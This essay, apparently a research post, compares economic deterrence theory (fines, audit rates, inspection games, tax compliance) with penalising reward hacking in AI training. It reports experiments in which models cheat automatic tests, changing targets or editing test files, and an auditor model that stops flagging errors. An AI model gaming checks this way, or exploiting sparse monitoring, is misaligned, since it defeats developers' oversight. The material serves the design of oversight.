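A developer can reduce the variance without adding bias by starting from a better guess than the proxy reward. Let m be a prediction of the gold reward, perhaps from a monitor that has read the output. The corrected reward becomes

m + (C/a) × (gold − m).

The average is still gold, whatever m is, by the same proof. The variance is (1 − a)/a × (gold − m)², so it depends on how far the prediction m is from gold. Statisticians call a prediction used this way a *control variate*.

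If a cheat has a gold reward of 0, a proxy reward of 1 and a checking rate of 0.02, using the proxy as the prediction gives a variance of 49. If a monitor predicts 0.3 instead, the variance falls to 4.4, close to what the proxy would give with ten times as many checks. The cheat now loses 0.7 every time, checked or not, and a check subtracts a further 15 instead of 50. This replaces most of the rare heavy penalty with a frequent mild one, but it requires a monitor that takes little enough compute to run on everything.

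This form is also *doubly robust*, meaning that it is unbiased if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. If the true checking rate is a and the developer uses a′, the error in the average is

(a/a′ − 1) × (gold − m).

Suppose the developer believes the checking rate is 0.02 when it is 0.025, and the prediction is off by 0.3. The error is 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075. It would be 0.25 if the proxy were used as the prediction. The predictor must be trained on data other than the checked outputs used for the correction. If it had memorised those outputs, it would make no errors on them, and the correction would be zero even if its predictions for unchecked outputs were wrong.

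*Prediction-powered inference* applies the same idea to a large set of AI labels and a small set of human ones. Suppose an AI judge passes 82% of 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers, the judge passes 80% and human reviewers pass 71%. The judge's pass rate seems nine percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 73%. If the reviewers reject 18 answers that the judge passed and agree on all the others, the standard error is 2.1 points, compared with 3.2 for the human labels alone. Reaching the same precision with only human labels would take nearly 300 more of them.

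Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use this kind of correction to train on pairs of answers labelled by which is better. They compute the training loss on many AI-labelled pairs, then subtract an estimate of its bias obtained from pairs labelled by both humans and the AI. Because the answers in these pairs may come from a different model, they weight each pair by how much more likely it would be in the AI-labelled set. If we ignore errors in the weights, the number of human labels affects their error bound only through its ratio to the rate at which the AI and humans disagree, so halving the disagreement rate has the same effect on the bound as doubling the number of human labels.

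More AI labels cannot remove all the noise. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that for n human labels, the variance of any unbiased gradient of this type is at least

σ²(1 − r²)/n,

where σ² is the variance of the gradient from one human label and r is the correlation between the gradients that human and AI labels give on the same example. With a correlation of 0.9, the AI labels can make each human label worth about five, even if there are millions of them. Reducing the noise further requires more human labels, a better AI judge or some bias.

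### Accepting some bias

Frankel and colleagues choose to accept bias. Their method gives the human correction a weight w between 0 and 1, and the bias is (1 − w)B, where B is the error in the average AI gradient. With w at 1 there is no bias, and with w at 0 the model can learn from AI labels alone. When AI labels are plentiful, the best weight is

w = B² / (B² + V),

where V is the lowest variance an unbiased gradient can have. If the squared bias is a quarter of that variance, w is 0.2 and the average squared error falls to a fifth of V. The program estimates these quantities during training and adjusts w as it goes.

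This suits a judge whose errors are small and stable. It is riskier against reward hacking, because bias pushes the model the same way at every update, while noise tends to cancel out over many updates. A model that learns to exploit the judge also increases B, and the program has only a few human labels for detecting the increase.

Another option is to limit the weights. With a checking rate of 0.02 and a maximum weight of 10, the variance of the penalty drops from 49 to about 2. But the average penalty also drops, from 1 to 0.2, so cheating that gains 1 still nets 0.8 on average. The limit caps the penalty just as an offender's limited wealth caps a fine, and the bias is largest for whatever people check least. Xia and colleagues limit the weights in one of their training methods, although their theoretical guarantees assume no limit.

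Developers can also train a reward model on the checked outputs and use it to score every output. Suppose a run has 600 steps of 256 rollouts, and people check 2% of them. That gives about 3,000 labels, including roughly 150 cheats if the model cheats in 5% of rollouts. The reward model can then penalise every cheat it detects, so developers don't need to multiply penalties by 50 to compensate for the low checking rate. But the reward model's mistakes bias the scores, and training will push the model towards outputs that are wrongly scored too high.

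More labels reduce this bias. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on different amounts of data labelled by the gold reward, then used each model to pick the best of 64 answers. With 5,000 labelled pairs, 42% of the apparent improvement did not appear in the gold reward. That share fell to 25% with 20,000 pairs and 17% with 80,000, so a few thousand labels may be too few to rely on alone. The developer can instead use the reward model's score as the prediction m and keep correcting it with weighted checks, which removes the bias on average and leaves only the noise from the reward model's errors.

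### Training runs with few trusted labels

Recent experiments show that checking only some answers can stop a model from cheating. Moya and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model to replace digits according to given rules. The automatic test checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. After ordinary GRPO training, 99.4% of answers passed the test but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the passing answers raised the correct share to 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they audited all of them.

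Their correction used the audits to estimate which changes to the model would make cheating less likely, and removed the part of each change that would affect how often answers passed. The correction is less dependable than these results suggest. When Li and colleagues used the original rule to train all the weights of a larger model, the model collapsed within one step, and they had to modify the method.

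Xia and colleagues tested their corrections on film reviews, summaries and dialogue, using trusted labels from stronger models rather than people. They made the AI judges favour the first answer, longer answers or answers typical of the judge itself, so the judges agreed with the trusted labels only 63–67% of the time. With trusted labels on 20% of the data, the corrected methods did better than simply mixing the two kinds of label, and nearly as well as training with trusted labels on all the data. Frankel and colleagues report that their adjustable method beat unbiased corrections on models of up to three billion parameters.

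Li and colleagues provide the most direct test of weighted penalties. In one of their two tasks, the programming environment of Wong and colleagues, a passing cheat earned 3.5 and an honest failure 0.5. When they audited random groups containing a third of the passing rollouts and gave each caught cheat −2.5, between 36% and 52% of rollouts were still cheating at the end. The expected-penalty rule may explain this result. Being caught lowers a cheat's reward by 6, which at a probability of one third averages 2, less than the 3 gained by cheating. Dividing the audit's effect on the advantages by the audit probability cut cheating to below 2% in two runs and to 3.4% in a third. With the same weighting, cheating fell to 0.8% in a single run that audited only a tenth of the groups.

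In the other task, a model with three billion parameters had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could cheat by changing the target. Li and colleagues audited 28% of the passing rollouts. A passing answer earned 1.2, and each caught cheat earned −5.94, so that cheats would earn −0.8 on average. By the end of every run with this penalty, fewer than 1% of rollouts cheated. A smaller average penalty worked less well. In one run they aimed for cheats to earn 0.2 on average, the same as a well-formed failure, and 15% of rollouts still cheated.

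The noise made the models less capable. On new problems, models trained with weighted penalties scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower than models trained by first auditing the groups with the fewest passing rollouts. Those groups come first because a cheat gains the most in them. In a group of 16, a cheat has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only rollout to pass, compared with 0.56 if twelve pass. Models trained by weighting the advantages instead of the rewards scored 8 to 11.5 points lower.

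A full audit pushes the model in the same average direction as the weighted advantages, and it scored within about two points of the targeted method, so the average direction was not the problem. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the randomness of the estimate and to which groups they audited. In one run they kept the weights but audited groups with few passes more often, which recovered 6.8 points. But they used 5,250 extra labels to choose the audit probabilities, more than three times as many as the run itself used.

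The targeted method avoids most of the noise by leaving some groups unaudited, so it is biased. This bias became a problem in the programming task when Li and colleagues gave caught cheats the same reward as honest failures. Cheating spread to groups in which most rollouts passed, and the share of cheats in groups with at least twelve passes rose from about half to over 80%. Auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left 46% of rollouts cheating.

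## Whether anyone will check and punish as promised

In these training experiments, a program audited the planned share of outputs and made every deduction in full. A state relies on people to check and punish. Jurors may acquit a defendant because the sentence seems too harsh, and inspectors may stop checking once they rarely find anything. Either failure makes the expected penalty smaller than planned.

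### Juries that refuse to convict

Becker noted that judges and juries might be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high. In his formula, the cost of catching and convicting offenders would then depend on the penalty, F, as well as on the probability of conviction, p. Halving p and doubling F could cost more than it saved, so a moderate penalty could be best even for offenders who dislike risk. Most later work ignored this possibility. Garoupa points out in *Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines when Courts Dislike Punishment* that the literature implicitly assumes courts are willing to enforce the maximum fine.

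Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, showed that when a court must be sure of guilt "beyond reasonable doubt", a higher penalty lowers the probability of conviction. The penalty and the probability are then no longer separate choices, and maximum penalties for every offence may even encourage crime.

Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, describe the decision as a choice between two possible mistakes. A judge who convicts may take F from an innocent person. A judge who acquits may let a guilty person get away with an offence of size A. If G is the probability of guilt, the judge convicts when

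(1 − G) × αF ≤ G × A,

where α is how much the judge minds a dollar of wrongful fine compared with a dollar of unpunished harm. The judge therefore needs G to be at least αF/(αF + A).

Suppose α is 1 and tipping a load of waste does $1,000 of harm. Among the owners whom inspectors catch, the evidence makes guilt 90% certain for half, 97% certain for another 45%, and 99% certain for the remaining 5%.

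| Fine | Certainty the judge needs | Caught owners convicted | Expected fine if inspectors always catch 20% | Expected fine if inspectors catch 20%, 5% and 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 83% | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $20,000 | 95% | 50% | $2,000 | $500 |
| $50,000 | 98% | 5% | $500 | $50 |

With the same number of inspections, the largest fine deters less than the smallest. If the state also follows Becker's argument and cuts inspections, the expected fine falls to $50, and every owner who saves $900 by tipping will tip. For an offence that does $10,000 of harm, the same judge would impose the $50,000 fine once 83% certain of guilt. This is a reason to make penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence, as Andreoni recommends, even when nobody can switch from one offence to another.

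Feess and colleagues tested whether larger fines make people less willing to punish, using 144 people in Bonn, most of them students. Half could take €4.80 meant for a children's charity. Each of the others acted as a judge, saw only whether the money was gone, and could impose a fine of €2.40 or €7.20. In some rounds, money that nobody took still had a 50% chance of disappearing. The larger fine made judges significantly less willing to punish in those rounds, but not in rounds where missing money proved theft.

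Judges were moderately less willing to impose the large fine than the small one. When guilt and innocence were equally likely, 18 of 34 judges were willing to impose the small fine and 14 of 33 the large one. Because judges imposed it less often, the large fine reduced theft by less than it would have if they had ignored its size.

### England's capital statutes

Eighteenth-century English law prescribed death for many thefts, including some pickpocketing, but Becker notes that the authorities seldom carried out the sentence for less serious crimes. Stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house was a capital offence, so jurors often valued the stolen goods at 39 shillings to spare defendants the death penalty. In 1830, bankers petitioned Parliament to abolish the death penalty for forgery because it made convictions hard to obtain.

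Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, measured juries' reluctance to convict when penalties are severe, using records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1772 to 1871. They compared verdicts for offences that had just ceased to be capital with verdicts for other offences, which was possible because Parliament abolished the death penalty for different offences at different times. They also studied the years when the American Revolution interrupted the transportation of convicts overseas. Juries convicted more often after punishments became milder, and the effect was large and lasting. This is strong evidence that severity lowers the chance of conviction, but the study did not measure how much crime the milder laws deterred.

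Police, prosecutors and judges can weaken a harsh law, as jurors can. Hjalmarsson told the American Economic Association that they too may be less willing to carry out a punishment they consider disproportionate.

### Penalties that seem unfair

Polinsky and Shavell (2000), in *The Fairness of Sanctions*, added the public's sense of fairness to the standard model. If double-parking does $10 of harm and the maximum fine is $10,000, then under the standard model the state can catch just one offender in a thousand and the expected fine will still equal the harm. If people will not accept a fine above $100, the state has to catch one in ten.

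In their main example, an offence does $1,000 of harm, offenders own $10,000, and people think $1,500 is the fair penalty. They object more the further the actual penalty is from that figure. Without this concern for fairness, the best policy is a $10,000 fine with a 0.08 probability of detection. With it, the best fine falls to $3,827 and the best probability rises to 0.17. The expected fine falls from $800 to $651, apparently because each increase in detection deters less when the fine is smaller. For the same reason, taking fairness into account can lower the best probability in some cases.

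Fairness also affects p directly. Police often depend on witnesses, and Polinsky and Shavell expect people to help more readily when they think the offender will receive a fair penalty.

### Firms too important to convict

A severe penalty on a company can hurt many people who did nothing wrong. In 2002, American prosecutors charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with obstructing an investigation into its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed in a fraud scandal. A jury convicted the firm. The court sentenced it to only a $500,000 fine and probation, but regulators barred convicted firms from auditing public companies, and Andersen gave up its licences. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had done no work for Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business.

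Prosecutors then used more deferred prosecution agreements, in which a company pays a penalty and promises reforms to avoid a conviction. HSBC paid $1.9 billion under such an agreement in 2012, after failing to stop drug traffickers from laundering money through the bank. The following year, Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges could damage the economy.

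A payment of $1.9 billion is still a penalty. Prosecutors may also have generalized too much from one unusual case. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff found in 2013 that no publicly traded American company convicted between 2001 and 2010 had failed because of its conviction. But managers respond to what they expect prosecutors to do, so if they believe that prosecutors will not risk destroying the company, the threat of destruction adds little to the expected penalty.

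### When inspectors stop looking

In Becker's model, the state chooses p and keeps to it. Suppose instead that inspectors decide each day whether checking is worth it to them. Watching a load costs them $40, and catching an owner is worth $500 to them in praise or promotion, regardless of the fine. As before, they notice 80% of the tipping they watch, and owners save $900 by tipping.

Game theorists call this situation an *inspection game*. If nobody tipped, inspectors would stop watching. Every owner would then tip, inspectors would watch every load, and owners would stop tipping again. Only one pair of rates leaves neither side with a reason to change:

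1. Watching a load gains an inspector 0.8 × $500 times the share of loads that owners tip. This equals the $40 cost when owners tip 10% of loads.
2. Tipping costs an owner an average of 0.8 × F times the checking rate. This equals the $900 saving when the checking rate is 900/(0.8F).

This pair is the game's *mixed equilibrium*. The table shows it for 10,000 loads a year.

| Fine | Loads watched | Loads tipped | Yearly cost of checks |
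|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 22.5% | 10% | $90,000 |
| $20,000 | 5.6% | 10% | $22,500 |
| $50,000 | 2.25% | 10% | $9,000 |

Making the fine ten times as large cuts checking to a tenth of its previous rate and leaves tipping unchanged. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, made this argument about criminals and the police. The fine appears only in the owners' calculation, which determines how often inspectors check. The amount of tipping depends only on the inspectors' calculation, so to halve it the state would have to halve the cost of a check or double what a catch is worth to an inspector.

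Checking less often still saves money on inspections, as Becker argued, but no fine, however high, deters the owners. They still tip 1,000 loads a year and do $1 million of damage.

### Objections to the penalty paradox

The result holds only if inspectors don't care how large the fine is. If they kept the fines they collected, each catch would earn them F, and the equilibrium share of loads tipped would be 40/(0.8F). That is 1% with a fine of $5,000 and 0.1% with a fine of $50,000. Inspectors would then also profit from accusing innocent owners.

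The fine must also be large enough to deter someone who knows they will be inspected. If an inspection catches 80% of tippers, a fine below $1,125 does not offset a $900 gain, so everyone tips. Raising the fine from $1,000 to $5,000 would cut tipping from 100% to 10%. *Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo, 2007) replaced Tsebelis's payoffs with ones based on empirical studies and found that severity may affect offending after all.

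Inspectors who consider the future may keep checking because they know owners will notice if they stop. Real people may also never reach the equilibrium, since at that point neither side gains by choosing those exact rates over others. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) uses evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread through a population, and argues that the paradox disappears in finite populations.

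Agarwal and colleagues review laboratory experiments and report that higher penalties lead people to inspect less, as Tsebelis predicted, but that offenders respond to penalties more than his equilibrium predicts. A harsher penalty can therefore reduce violations, though the drop in checking will cancel part of the benefit.

### Keeping a promise to check

The paradox disappears if the authority can commit to a checking rate. Suppose the state orders inspectors to watch a random 6% of loads and sets the fine at $20,000. Tipping then costs owners $960 on average, so none of them tips. As Becker argued, the state can double the fine and halve the checks, and owners still won't tip.

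A successful policy is hard to maintain because it looks wasteful. Inspectors watch 600 loads a year at a cost of $24,000 and never find anything. Stopping the inspections would save the money at once, but the damage would come later, when owners realised that nobody was watching.

The proof by Das and colleagues that higher penalties allow fewer audits relies on this kind of commitment, because the agency announces its policy before anyone applies. In their example, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 2, and the rest qualify for 1 but can lie to get 2. Auditing just over a quarter of the claims for the higher payment makes everyone truthful and gives the agency a payoff of about 1.88 per applicant. Once the honest claims are in, the agency could raise its payoff to 2 by skipping the audits. But if applicants expected that, they would all claim the higher payment, and the agency's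 payoff would be zero.

An authority can make the promise easier to keep by selecting inspections by random draw or by paying a separate body to check. It can also test its inspectors. Agarwal and colleagues cite the economist David Rahman, who showed in 2012 that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest. If the state secretly staged harmless tipping on just over 10% of loads, the inspectors in the example would have a reason to keep watching even if every owner complied.

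### A solver and an auditor trained together

The solver and auditor in the game that Agarwal and colleagues set up also play an inspection game. As before, Ω is the pressure on the solver to misbehave, and r_A − r_M is the reward it loses by failing an audit. The auditor learns as well. It earns r_catch for catching a bad answer, pays r_fp for challenging a good one, and pays r_audit for every audit. In the mixed equilibrium,

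share of honest answers = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp),

probability of an audit = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

Suppose r_catch is 1, r_fp is 0.2, r_audit is 0.1 and Ω is 1. Then the solver answers honestly 75% of the time. Raising the solver's penalty, r_A − r_M, from 5 to 50 cuts the probability of an audit from 0.2 to 0.02 but leaves the share of honest answers at 75%.

Agarwal and colleagues don't expect training to settle at this point, because learning in such games can cycle. They want an honest solver and an auditor that rarely needs to act, but this outcome is not an equilibrium when Ω is above zero. They therefore change the rewards during training to keep the two models near that outcome.

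In their experiment, both models started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model for programming. The solver wrote a program or declined the task. The auditor then wrote one test that the program should fail if it had a bug, or declined to challenge it. Training ran for 80 rounds:

1. A controller chose one of eight sets of rewards. Among other things, these varied the solver's penalty for a caught error from 0.4 to 1.8 and the auditor's reward for a catch from 0.75 to 1.7.
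2. The solver trained for 75 steps under those rewards, and then the auditor did.
3. The researchers scored the pair on separate tasks. A correct program that the auditor left alone was worth 1, a wrong one that it caught 0.5, declining 0.1, a false alarm −0.3, and an undetected wrong program −1.
4. The controller updated its estimate of how well that set of rewards worked, giving less weight to older results.

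The controller chose the next set by drawing a random guess at each set's value, with a wider spread for sets it had tried less, and picking the set with the highest guess. This method, *Thompson sampling*, mostly uses options that have done well but keeps testing uncertain ones.

Agarwal and colleagues report a 52% fall in coding "hallucinations", from about 60% wrong answers under fixed rewards to 29% under this scheme.

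Most of this fall came from declining tasks. When forced to attempt every task, the trained solver failed 58% of the time, not much better than the 62% at the start of training. But it chose well which tasks to decline, since it failed 86% of those it would have turned down. Each method had only one main training run, and the experiment did not vary penalties and checking rates separately, so it provides little evidence on whether severity can replace checking.

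One of the runs with fixed rewards shows more about commitment. Partway through, its auditor was declining to challenge 99.7% of programs. Agarwal and colleagues explain this as an inspection game in which, as correct programs became common in training, the auditor had too little reason to keep looking. That can't be the whole explanation, because the solver still got about 60% of the validation tasks wrong. Declining was also the safe choice under those rewards. The auditor lost nothing by declining when the program was wrong and earned 0.05 when it was right, but it lost 2 for an unusable test.

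They also proposed, but did not test, a design that includes a commitment to check. A trusted judge would review every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. Neither the solver nor the auditor would know which answers were randomly chosen, and both could lose reward for a missed error. The auditor could then no longer hide the solver's mistakes by never flagging anything.

### Automatic penalties and costly ones

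Several of these problems disappear when a training program applies the penalty. Deducting 50 points takes no more effort than deducting 5, and no person has to be willing to impose the penalty. The program can also randomly select a fixed share of outputs for inspection, so the checking rate won't fall as violations become rare, unless the checker is itself a model whose rewards favour doing nothing.

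The developer can still change the audit rate during training. If the first half of a run turns up no cheating, cutting the remaining audits looks like an easy saving, just as cutting inspections did to the state. Without them, training could reinforce any cheating that reappeared.

Commitment is again a problem when the penalty is to retrain, withdraw or shut down a model that people already use, because the developer loses revenue by carrying it out. Suppose a model earns $10 million a day and retraining would take it out of service for 30 days, costing the developer $300 million. If leaving a misbehaving model in service would cost $400 million in damages and lost customers, the developer would withdraw it only if at least 75% certain that it was misbehaving. If the model earned $15 million a day, withdrawing it would cost more than leaving it in service, even if the developer were certain.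 The threat is therefore least believable for the most valuable models. Keeping an older version ready to take over would make the threat more believable. If this reduced the loss from $300 million to $60 million, the developer would need to be only 15% certain.

A regulator doesn't lose this revenue, but it may hesitate to remove a model that hospitals or businesses depend on, as prosecutors hesitated to charge large banks. Suppose that after detecting a violation, a regulator would impose a $390 million fine 80% of the time, but would order a withdrawal costing the developer $10 billion only 2% of the time. The expected penalty is $312 million from the fine and $200 million from the withdrawal, so the fine deters more.

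## Why people pay taxes when audits are rare

People in rich countries pay most of the income tax they owe, even though audits are rare and penalties are moderate. The expected penalty from audits alone is tiny. People pay mainly because employers and banks report most income to the tax authority, so anyone who hides it is likely to be caught without an audit. This is consistent with Becker's argument, since the chance of being caught is much higher than the audit rate. Conscience explains part of the remaining compliance.

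### When hiding a dollar pays

Allingham and Sandmo (1972), in *Income tax evasion*, treated evasion as a gamble. Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, later restated their model. A taxpayer earns W, faces a tax rate t and hides an amount e. If the authority doesn't notice, the taxpayer keeps

Y = (1 − t)W + te.

If it does notice, the taxpayer pays θ on each hidden dollar, which covers both the tax and the penalty, and keeps

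Z = (1 − t)W − (θ − t)e.

The taxpayer chooses e to make (1 − p)U(Y) + pU(Z) as large as possible. When e is zero, Y and Z are equal, so hiding the first dollar changes expected utility by (t − pθ) times the slope of U. The taxpayer therefore hides something whenever

t > pθ.

This is true even of people who dislike risk, because hiding a single dollar carries negligible risk. Their dislike of risk only limits how much they hide.

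In the United States, the civil penalty for tax fraud is 75% of the unpaid tax. Someone with a tax rate of 22% who is caught therefore owes θ = 0.22 × 1.75, or 38.5 cents in tax and penalty per hidden dollar. Hiding a dollar saves money on average unless the chance of detection is above 1/1.75, or 57%, and this threshold is the same at every tax rate. The penalty for carelessness is 20%, which raises the threshold to 83%.

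Actual audit rates are far lower. The IRS, the US tax agency, has examined 0.3% of individual returns for 2021, the latest year for which the normal time limit on audits has passed. The table assumes that every audit finds the hidden dollar and proves fraud. It leaves out interest and the small chance of prosecution.

| Taxpayer's income | Share audited | Tax saved per hidden dollar | Expected payment if caught | Average gain |
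|---|---|---|---|---|
| All individuals (22% rate) | 0.3% | 22¢ | 0.1¢ | 21.9¢ |
| $1–5 million (37% rate) | 0.9% | 37¢ | 0.6¢ | 36.4¢ |
| $10 million or more (37% rate) | 6.6% | 37¢ | 4.3¢ | 32.7¢ |

To deter the taxpayer in the first row through audits alone, the state would have to take more than $73 for each hidden dollar, or 333 times the tax on it.

Risk aversion can't explain why people don't take this gamble. Economists often measure it with a coefficient that is 0.5 for the utility function √w used earlier and 1 for a logarithmic one. Most estimates for real people are in the low single digits. Suppose someone earns $60,000, pays a flat 22% and faces an audit rate of 0.3%. In the model, this person reports no income at all unless their coefficient is above about 12. They would need a coefficient of about 83 to hide only 15% of their income.

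Americans report much more than that. The IRS (2024) projected that they paid 85% of the tax they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time. The other 15% came to $696 billion, including $539 billion that people and companies understated on their returns. Some of this was error rather than evasion. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, estimates losses from fraud at $116 billion to $304 billion a year.

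The compliance figures are uncertain because the IRS projected them from audits of returns for 2014–2016, and audits miss some evasion. But no plausible correction would bring them close to the model's prediction.

### Income the authority can already see

The model's main error is using the audit rate as p, the probability of being caught. Sandmo points out that in most Western countries employers report wages directly to the tax authority, so an employee who understates them is almost certain to be discovered. For that income, p is close to 1 even if the authority audits almost nobody.

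Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues tested this explanation with the Danish tax authority in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). They drew a random sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited half of them, whether or not their returns looked suspicious, and did not audit the other half. The following year it sent some employees in both halves letters threatening an audit, either with certainty or with a probability of one half.

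The audits found that people had failed to report about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others had reported for them, but roughly 40% of the income that only they could report. Third parties reported about 95% of Danish income, so overall evasion was only around 2%. The threatening letters led people to declare more of the income that only they could report, but had almost no effect on the rest, nearly all of which they were already declaring. Having income that nobody else reported also predicted evasion much better than age, sex, marital status or church membership did.

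This is strong evidence because the authority chose whom to audit at random, and the same population treated the two kinds of income so differently. But it doesn't separate the effect of reporting from other differences between, say, a salary and a plumber's cash earnings. The audits would also have missed some undeclared cash work, so the true gap is probably larger.

The same pattern appears in the United States, where taxpayers report wages with 99% accuracy but misreport about 55% of income on which the IRS gets little or no information from others (Johnson, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*). Employers also withhold tax from wages, so a worker who wanted to evade it would have to get the money back from the state.

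The checking that supports this is cheap and almost universal. In the 2025 fiscal year, the IRS received 4.5 billion information returns from employers, banks and other third parties, or about 28 for every individual tax return. Its computers compare these with what taxpayers declare. The agency closed 987,460 cases that began with a mismatch, about twice the number of audits it closed (497,621). The audits brought in far more money per case, but that comparison understates the value of matching, which mainly works by deterring people from trying to hide their wages.

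Third-party reports work only if the third party is honest. An employer and a worker could agree to report a lower wage and share the tax they save. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez argue in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* that large firms can rarely keep such an agreement secret, because they need accurate accounts to run the business and any one of their many employees could reveal it. A report from a small firm without proper books is much less reliable.

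Audits may still matter for the remaining income. The IRS started 30% fewer individual audits in fiscal year 2025 than in 2024, according to the Treasury's inspector general, cited in CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*. If the theory is right, wage reporting should hardly change and self-employed people should declare less income. Nobody can check this yet, because the IRS has delayed its next compliance estimates.

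### Paying without being made to

Americans declare nearly half of the income that the IRS has almost no information about, while the model predicts that they would declare none of it. Some overestimate the chance of an audit. The IRS also picks out suspicious returns, so large evaders face a higher risk of audit than average. Others may think that they ought to pay.

Sandmo adds this motive to the model by subtracting a term B(e), the bad conscience that comes from hiding e. The condition for hiding the first dollar becomes

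t > pθ + B′(0)/U′,

where B′(0) is the discomfort from hiding that dollar. Sandmo calls the extra term a "conscience tax". For the taxpayer in the first row of the table, it would have to be worth about 22 cents per dollar to prevent evasion. A social stigma that applies only to people who are caught has a similar effect in the model, but it would do little at an audit rate of 0.3%.

Economists use the term *tax morale* for motives to pay taxes other than fear of punishment. In their review *Tax Morale* (2014), Luttmer and Singhal included a sense of duty, a willingness to pay in return for public services, the influence of other people and long-standing cultural habits. They concluded that these motives matter but are hard to tell apart and hard to change. They also warned against treating morale and enforcement as alternatives, since people may be more willing to pay when they believe the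 state makes others pay too.

Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016) studied an unenforced tax to measure the effect of conscience by itself. The Protestant church in Bavaria charges its members a small local tax and had never checked whether they paid the right amount. About a fifth of the members paid at least what they owed. Many paid exactly the right amount, which suggests a sense of duty rather than generosity, since a donor would have no reason to choose that figure.

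The church then sent letters telling randomly chosen members that it would check a stated share of payments, and these members paid more. The people who had been paying out of duty did not start paying less. So conscience can sustain some compliance without checks, but in this case four in five people did not pay in full. Church members may feel a stronger or weaker duty to their church than to the state.

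Governments have tested many letters that appeal to taxpayers' conscience, since letters cost little to send. In Minnesota in the 1990s, letters about the duty to pay tax had no clear effect on the income people reported. People on low and middle incomes did report more after receiving a letter that said their returns would be closely examined. In Britain, Hallsworth, List and colleagues found that people paid overdue tax sooner after reading that nine in ten people pay on time. They had already declared that tax, so the letter sped up payment without making their declarations more honest.

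Antinyan and Asatryan combined the results of such experiments in *Nudging for Tax Compliance*. Simple reminders raised the share of people who complied by 2.7 percentage points. Mentioning moral reasons added another 1.4 points, while mentioning audits and penalties added 3.2. Both effects are small compared with the effect of third-party reporting. But they only show how much a letter can change people's tax morale, not how strong it already was.

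### Fines that weaken other motives

If people comply partly out of duty, a penalty could do harm by leading them to see noncompliance as something they can pay for instead of a breach of duty. Psychologists and economists call this *crowding out*. It would weaken Becker's argument, which relies on people's other motives staying the same when a state cuts checks and raises fines.

The best-known example comes from Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They studied ten day-care centres in Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for arriving more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Late collections at the six centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks. The centres dropped the fine twelve weeks after introducing it, but lateness stayed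 at the higher level.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the teacher's patience as a favour they should not abuse, and that the fine turned it into a service they could buy. They also offer an explanation that doesn't assume parents' moral views changed. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. Parents learned from the small fine that nothing worse would follow.

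In either case, the fine was very small. By comparison, the fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels at the time. The result shows that a mild penalty can be worse than none, as in Hörisch and Strassmair's theft experiment, but not that a heavy penalty would have failed.

Later research suggests that crowding out is real but not universal. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) reviewed 50 experiments and found that incentives often weakened people's willingness to act for others but sometimes strengthened it. Haselhuhn and colleagues found that customers of a video-rental shop returned films on time more often after paying a late fee, though the effect faded. The German church experiment tested directly for crowding out in tax payments and found none. The risk is therefore greatest where a small fine replaces a norm that was working, and modest for a tax that people already see as compulsory.

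### Checking every output cheaply

The tax evidence suggests that developers of AI systems might get more from checking every rollout with a simple program than from larger penalties. Suppose cheating earns a model two thirds of a point more than honest work, as in the first training example. If a careful reviewer reads 2% of rollouts, catches 95% of the cheats among them and never accuses an honest one, the probability of detection is 0.019, and the penalty must exceed 35 points to outweigh the gain from cheating. A program that compares the test files before and after every rollout might catch only 60% of cheats and wrongly flag 5% of honest work, but a penalty of about 1.2 points would be enough. Honest rollouts would lose 0.06 points on average, and training would discourage three cheats in five instead of one in 53. This difference matters more in training than in tax because a model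 learns mainly from the penalties it receives.

Experiments by Wong and colleagues give some support to this idea. Simulated monitors with random errors, at 70% or 90% accuracy, suppressed cheating as well as or better than realistic monitors that were at least as accurate before training. For broad verification, it seems to matter more that a monitor's errors are random than that its initial accuracy is high. An employer's wage report has a similar advantage, because the worker can't influence it. A monitor that reads the model's own account of its work is more like a tax authority relying on a return that nobody else can confirm.

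Developers can also remove the opportunity to cheat, as tax withholding does. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained some models on programming problems with known loopholes and others on a version with every loophole closed. The second group could not get reward by cheating, so no penalty was needed. This works only for loopholes that developers know about. A program that monitors the test files will not detect a misleading summary, much as the IRS has no record of a cash payment. For such behaviour, the probability of detection may still be close to the rate of careful review.

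### What a model does when nobody checks

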